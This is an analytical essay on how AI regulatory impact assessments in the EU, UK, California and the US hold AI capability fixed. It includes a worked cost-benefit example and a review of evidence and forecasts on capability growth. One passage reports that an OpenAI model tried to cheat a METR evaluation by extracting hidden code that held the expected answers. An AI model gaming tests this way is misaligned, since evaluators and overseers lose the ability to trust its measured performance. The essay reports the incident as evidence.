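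They were uncertain partly about AI and partly about courts, foreign copyright laws and a new market for licences. The officials of 2023 had been no more confident. They wrote that "the potential impacts can not be accurately estimated at this stage", and gave estimates to the nearest £100,000 to show how the method would work.

The later document forecasts that if AI grows as earlier general-purpose technologies did, the industry will expand by 10% to 40% a year, from £12 billion of economic output in 2024 to between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. A range like this is easier to defend than the single path in the 2023 model, whose growth rates implied that Britain would have about 3,500 AI companies in 2024. The UK government now puts the number at just under 6,000. Better counting may explain part of the gap, but officials seem to have set growth rates too low even for the inputs they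 did not hold fixed.

Leaving out monetary estimates avoids projecting today's AI ten years ahead, but ministers then can't tell whether an option needs £10 million or £10 billion of benefits to be worthwhile. The government has promised a full assessment with any future copyright bill, so the problem of projecting AI ahead will return.

### California's automated-decision rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) proposed a package of rules under the state's privacy law. One part covers automated decision-making technology, software that makes significant decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Companies would have to tell people before using this software and let them opt out. Other parts would require companies to assess privacy risks and audit their cybersecurity.

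Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) produced the state's official cost estimate, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, critiqued it in detail in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He reports that the economists assumed programmers would need 240 to 360 hours per company to carry out the automated-decision rules, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810. They based this on their "own understanding of the regulatory delta", meaning the gap between the old and new rules, and on what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package. They also assumed that a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours.

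Nobody knew how many of the 52,326 companies under the privacy law would have to do this work, so the economists averaged three guesses: a quarter, half and all of them. The first-year cost came to $835 million for automated decisions and $207 million for risk assessments. With cybersecurity audits and changes to existing rules, the whole package would cost about $3.4 billion.

For later years, the agency used a rule of thumb that each year would cost 15% to 30% of the first, starting near the top of the range and gradually falling. If the share falls in even steps from 30% in year two to 15% in year ten, the package costs about $9.7 billion over the decade before discounting. The agency's own figure was $9.725 billion, so it probably did something very similar.

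Nearly two-thirds of that total comes from the later years, so the rule of thumb matters more than the hours that the economists got from industry. The rule works if companies set up their procedures once and then keep them up to date. The economists allowed for some new products by including, in the later-year share for risk assessments, new assessments when a company starts using personal data in a new way. But the estimated cost falls on the same schedule however AI changes. A bank that replaces its credit-scoring formula in year six with a system that interviews applicants may have to repeat most of the first year's work.

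The agency later cut the ten-year estimate to $4.835 billion by narrowing the scope of the rules, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The state has since approved the rules, and companies must comply with the automated-decision part from 1 January 2027, according to Foley & Lardner's *Updated CCPA Regulations Approved by California Office of Administrative Law*.

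California also estimated the benefits and valued them much higher than the costs, according to *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*, a news report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That comparison covers the whole package of rules. Automated decisions made up only about a quarter of the original first-year cost, and cybersecurity audits well over half, so a large net benefit for the package is weak evidence that the benefits of the AI rules exceed their costs.

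### A federal estimate of 5,000 hours

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed a narrower rule that would require companies with very large AI models or computing clusters to report to it every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total and apply to between zero and 15 companies. That averages 333 hours per company if the rule applies to 15 companies, or 1,000 if it applies to five.

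Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The bureau gave no dollar figure, a common omission in American paperwork estimates. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that found no dollar figure in 76 of 200 such estimates. One estimate was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

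A single yearly figure is also fixed more strictly than the British one, because even the number of companies stays the same. The rule would have covered companies above set technical thresholds, and more companies cross them as computing gets cheaper. The estimate was never tested, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the rule.

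### Asking chatbots for the hours

Rinehart thought the official American figures were too low, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at an affected company and estimate the hours needed in the first year and in each later year.

| Hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
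| California risk assessment, later years | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

He concluded that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden. The first-year figures are mixed, since ChatGPT's were often below the official ones. Going by the chatbots' answers, a later year of risk assessments costs roughly 40% to 60% as much as the first, compared with 15% to 30% in the official estimates. Most of California's ten-year total depends on that share.

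This evidence is still thin. No company timed the work, the chatbots' estimates for the federal rule differed by a factor of four, and their answers may just reflect what people usually write about compliance. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the chatbots' estimates as a gut check.

His ten-year totals also seem to be ten times too high. Using the official hours, he puts the cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. But $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each of the next nine, discounted at his rate of 2%, come to between $1.8 billion and $2.8 billion. The totals he based on the chatbots' hours have the same problem, though the hours themselves are unaffected.

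His other corrections were to assume that every company would have to comply and, in one version, to replace staff wages with consultants' fees. Both raise the cost, but neither accounts for changes in AI over the ten years. He used AI to estimate how long the paperwork takes, but he didn't include any year in which AI does more of it.

The table below sets these documents beside the EU study of 2021.

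| Document | Horizon | What grows | What stays fixed | What the authors concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, EU, 2021 | 2020–2025 | AI spending; compliance work companies already do | Hours, wage, cost per unit, high-risk share | They call it a linear projection |
| Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2023 | 2023–2032 | Revenue, companies, systems per company, regulators' staff | Cost per system, high-risk share, effect on trust | New technology could make the analysis outdated |
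| UK government, copyright, 2026 | No money values; industry forecast to 2030 | AI industry, by 10–40% a year | No priced costs or benefits to hold fixed | The evidence is changing too fast to price the options |
| Behnke and colleagues, California, 2024 | Ten years | Nothing in the costs, which fall after year one | First-year hours and wages; the 15–30% rule | They state the 15–30% rule openly |
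| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024 | One year | Nothing | 5,000 hours in total | They give a range for companies, but not for hours |
| Rinehart, 2025 | Ten years | Nothing | One range of hours for every later year | The estimates are "heroic" |

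## Which way does the assumption bias the result?

Assuming that AI capabilities stay fixed can make a rule look better or worse than it is. Officials in Brussels and London put money values mainly on compliance costs, so the error in their totals depends mostly on whether compliance gets cheaper or more expensive as AI improves. But the harm a rule prevents and the benefits it delays may change more than compliance costs do.

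### Adding capability to the formula

Let K stand for capability and Kᵢ for capability in year i, with the first year as year 0. The net present value of a rule is then:

NPV = Σ [e(Kᵢ) · H(Kᵢ) − C(Kᵢ) − F(Kᵢ)] / (1 + r)ⁱ

Here H is harm without the rule, e the share averted, C compliance cost, F forgone benefit and r the discount rate. Writing H(Kᵢ) means that harm in year i depends on what AI can do in year i. An analyst who holds capability fixed replaces every Kᵢ with K₀, the capability of the first year. The error in year i, before discounting, is the true net benefit minus the estimated one:

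Error in year i = [e(Kᵢ) · H(Kᵢ) − C(Kᵢ) − F(Kᵢ)] − [e(K₀) · H(K₀) − C(K₀) − F(K₀)]

Assuming fixed capabilities understates a rule's net benefit if harm grows, or if the rule averts a larger share of it, while everything else stays the same. The assumption overstates the net benefit if compliance costs or forgone benefits grow instead.

When several terms change at once, the net effect depends on their sizes as well as their growth rates. Suppose a rule averts €10 million of harm a year and costs €8 million in compliance. If both grow by 10%, the net benefit rises by €0.2 million, because averted harm grows by €1 million and compliance costs grow by €0.8 million.

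The UK government warns officials that if they underestimate the costs and risks of business as usual, government action will look less worthwhile than it is. This is true of the harm, H, alone. It can be false for AI, because the same progress that increases H may also make the rule less effective or make the products it delays more valuable.

Using a single K is a simplification, because the AI that does the harm may be a different product from the AI a compliance department uses to write reports, and the two may improve at different speeds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that improvements need not advance every ability equally, and that a better model does not automatically get broader permissions or more real-world influence. The formula also assumes that the rule doesn't affect K. That is reasonable for a narrow rule about one product, but an analysis of a rule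 that slowed AI development would need one path for K with the rule and another without it.

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants companies to test AI financial advisers before selling them. In the first year, bad advice would cost customers €50 million. The tests would prevent 20% of that, or €10 million. Compliance would cost €8 million, and delays to good products would cost customers €5 million. The rule would therefore have a net cost of €3 million that year.

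The analysis covers ten years at a discount rate of 3.5%, with the first year undiscounted. The number of customers stays the same, so any change comes from what the advisers can do.

| Yearly change | Capability fixed | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without the rule | 0 | +25% | +25% |
| Share of harm averted | 0 | 0 | −25% |
| Compliance cost | 0 | −10% | 0 |
| Forgone benefit | 0 | +10% | +25% |

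In Case A, the advisers move from savings accounts to pensions and mortgages, so their mistakes cost more. The tests still catch a fifth of the harm, and companies use AI to do some of the paperwork. In Case B, harm grows just as fast, but the tests suit the first year's products and catch less and less of it. Customers also lose more from delays, because the products they are waiting for improve faster. All of these rates are invented, and neither case is a forecast.

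| Net benefit, € million | Capability fixed | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Year 2 | −3.0 | −0.2 | −4.9 |
| Year 3 | −3.0 | 3.1 | −7.0 |
| Year 4 | −3.0 | 7.0 | −9.5 |
| Year 5 | −3.0 | 11.8 | −12.5 |
| Year 6 | −3.0 | 17.7 | −16.0 |
| Year 7 | −3.0 | 25.0 | −20.3 |
| Year 8 | −3.0 | 34.1 | −25.5 |
| Year 9 | −3.0 | 45.4 | −31.8 |
| Year 10 | −3.0 | 59.6 | −39.7 |
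| **Net present value** | **−25.8** | **156.7** | **−137.0** |

With capability fixed, the rule loses about €26 million. In Case A it gains about €157 million, so the fixed estimate would lead the government to reject a good rule. In Case B it loses about €137 million, so the government would be right to reject it, but the fixed estimate would show only about a fifth of the loss avoided.

If the example had started with a small gain instead of a small loss, Case B could have led the government to adopt a bad rule. The assumption therefore favours neither regulation nor deregulation in general, and readers can't tell which way to adjust an assessment's result just from knowing that it held AI capabilities fixed.

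The two cases differ most in the share of harm averted. In Case B, harm without the rule rises by 25% a year while the share averted falls by 25% a year, so the amount of harm averted shrinks by about 6% a year (1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94). In year ten, bad advice would cost customers €373 million without the rule, and the tests would avert only 1.5% of that. If the share had stayed at 20% and the rest of Case B were unchanged, the rule would have had a net benefit of €66 million. It would break even if the share fell by a little under 5% a year.

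The share may fall for some rules. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a possible "governance window", in which a few large organisations have far better AI than everyone else and regulators can target their rules more precisely. The window may close as strong models become common. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, capability growth alone doesn't prove that safeguards are falling behind, because the outcome also depends on the initial level of protection and how people respond.

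The benefits lost to a rule depend on what it delays. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, argues that the economic gains will probably come mainly from applying AI rather than developing it. If so, the lost benefits may be much greater when a rule delays a useful product in every bank than when it requires a few developers to test their largest models, even if both rules cost the same to comply with.

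### Why the discount rate can't correct the error

The example uses the discount rate in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026). The government has since cut that rate to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported in November. At 3%, the three results are about −€26 million, +€162 million and −€141 million, so the cut makes little difference here.

Changing the discount rate can't correct for leaving out AI progress. A lower rate gives more weight to later years, when AI is most capable, but discounting still multiplies each year's whole net benefit by one number. It can't make harm grow while compliance costs fall. If every year shows a loss of €3 million, the total is negative at any rate.

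*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), the study behind the cut, recommended that the discount rate account only for timing and for the risk that a project shares with the wider economy. Other changes over time, such as an ecosystem becoming scarcer, belong in the yearly costs and benefits. By the same principle, changes in AI capability belong there too.

They also found that British practice was inconsistent. The old 3.5% discount rate included two percentage points for expected growth in consumption per person, but some departments assumed a different growth rate for their projects' net benefits. A fixed-capability analysis has a more extreme version of this problem. Its discount rate assumes that people in year ten will be richer, presumably partly because of better technology, but the analysis assumes they will still have the AI of year one.

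### The error grows with the horizon

| Net present value, € million | Capability fixed | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 years | −8.7 | −0.3 | −14.3 |
| First 5 years | −14.0 | 16.4 | −33.7 |
| First 10 years | −25.8 | 156.7 | −137.0 |
| First 11 years | −27.9 | 211.6 | −172.0 |

The totals are all negative and fairly close together over three years, but far apart over ten. In Case A, the error grows sixfold, from €30 million after five years to €183 million after ten, because harm grows by 25% a year while discounting reduces it by only 3.5%. The last three years account for two-thirds of the ten-year error.

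The eleventh year, which British guidance would include, adds €55 million to the result in Case A. With capability fixed, it would hardly matter whether the analysis covered ten years or eleven.

Growth rates like these may not last for a decade. But if AI stopped improving after year five of Case A, and each later year repeated that one, the rule would still gain €63 million. The fixed estimate would be wrong by €89 million, even though its assumption of no further progress would be correct for half the period. The error can also shrink over a longer horizon if changes in one term begin to offset changes in another.

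### Correcting one term at a time

An analyst who realises that AI will improve may update only the easiest number to change. The present value of each term shows how this can bias the result.

| Present value over ten years, € million | Capability fixed | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 86.1 | 269.7 | 66.7 |
| Compliance cost | 68.9 | 46.2 | 68.9 |
| Forgone benefit | 43.0 | 66.8 | 134.8 |
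| Net present value | −25.8 | 156.7 | −137.0 |

Suppose Case B is what will happen, and the analyst correctly forecasts that harm will grow by 25% a year but changes nothing else. Harm averted rises to €269.7 million, and the rule appears to have a net benefit of about €158 million. (The similarity to the result in Case A is a coincidence.) The original estimate was too high by €111 million. The revised one is too high by €295 million and has the wrong sign.

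The same thing can happen in the other direction. If Case A is true and the analyst updates only the forgone benefit, the estimated loss grows from €26 million to €50 million, even though the rule will produce a large gain.

Some partial corrections help. In Case B, updating only the forgone benefit gives a loss of €118 million, fairly close to the true figure. But the analyst can't know it is close without a rough idea of the other terms. Harm and the share averted need particular care because the formula multiplies them, so a large error in either carries over to the whole benefit.

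Economists who study environmental rules have found a similar problem. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes a hypothetical rule that officials expect to cost 100 factories $200,000 each. Instead, 200 factories have to comply, at $100,000 each. The total is $20 million, as forecast, but the factories were cleaner to begin with and the rule removes a third less pollution than expected. A reviewer who corrected only the cost per factory would wrongly cut the total to $10 million.

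This also happens with real rules. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), the journal version of the study, found that regulators had overestimated total costs for 14 of 28 rules and underestimated them for three. These errors often came from misjudging how much a rule would achieve, so the benefits may have been overestimated too. Lowering only the cost estimates would have made some of those rules look better than they were.

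Analysts also can't safely apply a standard reduction to every cost estimate on the grounds that technology improves. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, compared 18 pairs of forecast and later costs and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were right on average. He thought their inaccuracy was a bigger problem than any bias. Eighteen pairs are too few to show that the forecasts were unbiased, but the study is a poor basis for a general correction.

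### When the ranking changes

The assumption can also change which version of a rule comes out best. Suppose a lighter rule for financial advisers requires companies to test only their advice on loans. In the first year, it averts 10% of the harm, with €3 million in compliance costs and €1 million in forgone benefits. Each term then changes at the same rate as under the full rule.

| Net present value, € million | Capability fixed | Case A | Case B |
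|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighter rule | 8.6 | 104.2 | −19.4 |
| Full rule | −25.8 | 156.7 | −137.0 |

The lighter rule is best if capability is fixed, the full rule is best in Case A, and having no rule is best in Case B. An official who assumed fixed capability would therefore recommend the lighter rule even if Case A or Case B were true. The lighter rule is not the worst option in either case, though, so it might appeal to a minister who doesn't know which is more likely.

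The UK government requires officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option, and suggests asking what change would make another option better. Officials usually do this for a cost or a price, but they could also do it for a growth rate. If only harm changes, the full rule's benefits begin to exceed its costs when harm grows by about 6% a year, and it becomes better than the lighter rule at about 13%. Officials could publish both numbers without forecasting AI progress, and ministers could then ask people who do forecast it whether 13% is plausible.

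## How far can capability growth be predicted over the life of a rule?

The growth rates in the financial adviser example were arbitrary. An official could find many measurements of AI progress to replace them, but most cover only a year or two, while the British and Californian assessments cover ten. The measurements show that capability does not stay constant for even one year, but they are much less useful for predicting capability in year eight.

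### What changed in about a year

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring economic value. It gives AI agents projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two slightly older models in the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, so roughly half of the rise came with a single release. To hand 41% of its freelance work to AI, a company would still have to find out which projects the AI could do as well as a professional.

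FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its Tier 4 problems was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. An official who plotted the scores would see a steep climb and then a flat line, even if capabilities kept growing, because a saturated test can't measure further progress.

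Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale so that models can be compared over a longer period. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, a gain that would have taken about four months at the old pace. Epoch judged this to be ahead of the trend. One release is weak evidence of a new trend, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the score within days, so the jump was not limited to one company.

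Points on the index are not percentages, so a model at 174 is not 3% better than one at 169. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, like the degrees on a thermometer. Without such units, an analyst can say that AI improved and roughly when, but "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning.

### Task time horizons

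The best-known measure tries to solve this by using human working time as its unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They timed human experts on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted a curve to the agents' successes and failures. The curve has this form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

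Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, h was 2 hours 17 minutes.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also depends on how reliable a user needs the AI to be. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted at the time that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer with no background on the project could do in two hours.

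*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

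The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate can also mislead if multiplying the horizon by the same factor is not equally hard at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

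Capability is also getting harder to measure as models improve. METR considered its previous set of tasks unreliable above 16 hours, and in the new set most of the human completion times are estimates. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

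### The case for holding capability fixed

There is a serious case for holding capability fixed on purpose, though some officials probably do it out of habit. The argument is that official analysis should rest on evidence, and an analyst can show where last year's hours and harms came from but can't do that for 2035. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several such arguments in order to criticise them. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI is not meaningful, because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions."

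That objection is strong against a percentage estimate of the risk of human extinction, but weaker against measures with several years of data. It also applies to holding capability constant, because an analyst who uses this year's hours for 2035 is forecasting zero growth, which the data contradict. Casper and his co-authors add that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

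Macgillivray (2024), who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, argues in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* that because nobody knows AI's trajectory, regulation should not depend on a particular forecast, and policymakers should pay close attention to harms that are already happening. A fixed-capability estimate does depend on a forecast, because it assumes that capabilities will not change.

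A harder argument to answer is that fixing capability stops people from choosing forecasts that suit them. Without a fixed level, a ministry that wants a rule could pick a forecast in which harm rises sharply, and an industry group could pick one in which compliance becomes free. But even with a fixed level, an analyst can choose which year's systems to use, and the EU's estimates would look different if they described the systems of 2025 instead of those of 2020. A published range from forecasters outside the ministry, chosen before anyone has seen the result, would limit manipulation better than a fixed level does, though a minister could still quote only one end of it.

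Sceptics can also point to good recent evidence that benchmark gains need not become economic effects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, though two of them top Epoch's index. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

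Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmarks would predict for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, where the real horizon was about nine minutes. He derived the predicted horizons from Epoch's index rather than from METR's own tests, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. Even if the gap is half as large as he thinks, an official who puts a benchmark trend directly into a cost estimate will overstate what AI does in an office.

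This evidence does not justify assuming zero growth. The Remote Labor Index, which uses paid work, rose sixteenfold in thirteen months. Even Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing, though much more slowly than the benchmarks implied. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests one reason for the difference. It found a speed-up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. The analysis of a rule about AI in coding may therefore need a faster growth rate than the analysis of a rule about AI in social work.

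### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest argument for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will be important but will affect the economy in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Factories took decades to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slow for AI too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, however fast research advances.

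If they are right, AI's effects over a rule's first ten years will be much smaller than benchmark results suggest, and a fixed-capability estimate may be fairly accurate for some uses. For example, a hospital that takes six years to approve a diagnostic system will be using old software for most of those ten years.

Slow diffusion mostly delays growth in the capability of the AI systems in use. If every hospital runs three years behind the best available system, then in year ten it uses the system of year seven, which may be very different from the system of year one. Capability in use grows as fast as frontier capability did three years earlier. It would stay flat only if the delay lengthened by a year every year. The EU and British assessments also assumed that use of AI would grow quickly, so slow diffusion can't justify their fixed unit costs.

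Reviews, such as the one the EU planned after five years, can correct mistakes, but they come after ministers have made the choice that the estimate is meant to inform. Five years is also a long wait if the best agent can go from completing almost no freelance projects to completing two in five in thirteen months. A review works better when the original analysis recorded what AI was expected to do by then, so that reviewers can see where the analysis went wrong.

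### How past forecasts fared

Forecasts have been both too high and too low, sometimes within weeks. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6's was estimated at about twelve hours.

That result cast doubt on a more cautious forecast. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March she thought this much too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's figure in November was about 40 hours, at the top of her original range and well below her revised guess, though METR had changed its tasks in between and the year is not quite over.

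Cotra's January forecast is a fair test of the fixed-capability assumption. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, and she predicted 24 hours. The November figure was 1.7 times her forecast, about twice the estimate from a simple extension of the long-run trend (a little under 20 hours), and eight times the estimate that assumed no change.

Panels did no better than individuals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected predictions of the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

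Assessments of *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, vary greatly with the measure used. In August 2025 commenters on tdo's posts noted that it put coding scores at 85% by the end of that month, when the best was about 75%. In November 2026 Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged progress to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam found in the same month that it overstated what AI could do in real work by a factor of more than 100. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that the scenario's own forecasters moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

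### Extending a trend for one year and for ten

Short-run forecasts are often wrong by a factor of about two, which is tolerable in a cost-benefit analysis. Over the period such an analysis normally covers, the same kind of error becomes enormous. The table projects growth from a task horizon of 40 hours, using METR's older doubling time of seven months and its latest one of 3.6 months.

| Years ahead | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Ratio between them |
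|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times | 10 times | 3 |
| 3 | 35 times | 1,024 times | 29 |
| 10 | 145,000 times | 10.8 billion times | 75,000 |

Extended over ten years, the slower trend reaches tasks that would take one person nearly 3,000 years, and the faster one reaches tasks that would take more than 200 million years. Neither number is meaningful. Cotra doubts that the measure makes sense even for tasks of several months, since a team can usually split those into shorter ones.

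The doubling time may not hold either. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training method behind the recent gains took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November, and it may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. The estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

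Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why such a speed-up makes a steady trend unlikely. Progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so doubling its overall pace requires speeding up the researchers by perhaps four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so AI has to help more each year just to maintain the new pace. Growth accelerates if AI's help increases faster than that and slows if it levels off, so an analyst who assumes a constant growth rate for ten years excludes both possibilities.

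### How far forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039. A ten-year assessment that starts in 2027 ends before 2039, but an official who accepts the experts' forecasts can't treat the possibility as negligible.

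These dates may be too late. The median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030 among the same experts, 2028 among the superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Extending METR's trend from the Mythos result in May gives a date between October 2026 and early 2027, depending on the doubling time. Most respondents had probably not seen that result, which shows how quickly a panel's answers can go out of date.

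In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier paper on the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Asking more experts therefore won't settle how fast capabilities will grow, and an official who reports only the median forecast leaves out both sources of variation.

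Better information about today's AI systems may not resolve disagreement about future ones. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of its staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff know more about the technology than most people but also have a financial interest in its success, so neither figure is an obvious choice for an official baseline.

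### Which quantities can bear a number

| Quantity | What an analyst can defend |
|---|---|
| Score of current systems on a named test | A number, with its margin of error |
| Time that firms now need for a compliance task | A number, if someone has timed it recently |
| Longest task AI can do in one year's time | A range, of about 3 to 10 times today's |
| The same in three years | A range of about 35 to 1,000 times, if the trend lasts |
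| Performance in ordinary workplaces over the next few years | A range that starts well below the benchmark figure |
| Capability in year ten | Several scenarios, including one in which progress stalls |
| Year in which AI outperforms most professionals | A range of decades |

The first two rows describe the present. The British and European assessments took figures of this kind and multiplied them by ten years or by a growing market. The figures were often reasonable for the year in which officials collected them. By the third year, the range for the best systems is so wide that any single number within it reflects the analyst's choice more than the evidence. For a rule that covers a slow-moving product, such as software that a regulator must approve before sale, the analyst may be able to narrow the range by checking which systems are awaiting approval.

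## Do compliance costs rise or fall as AI improves?

In the financial adviser example, compliance costs fell by 10% a year in Case A and stayed flat in Case B. In practice, better AI can lower compliance costs by doing more of the work that a rule requires, but it may also raise them by taking more work to test, protect and supervise.

### The case for cheaper compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own, which the paper calls automated compliance. The two usually take opposite sides in debates about regulating AI, so the paper doesn't simply represent one side's view.

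Much of the work that AI safety rules require is done on a computer. An AI agent could run safety tests on another model, probe it for weaknesses, watch for security incidents and compile the results into a report. It could also track changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, train staff, file the reports and write to the regulator.

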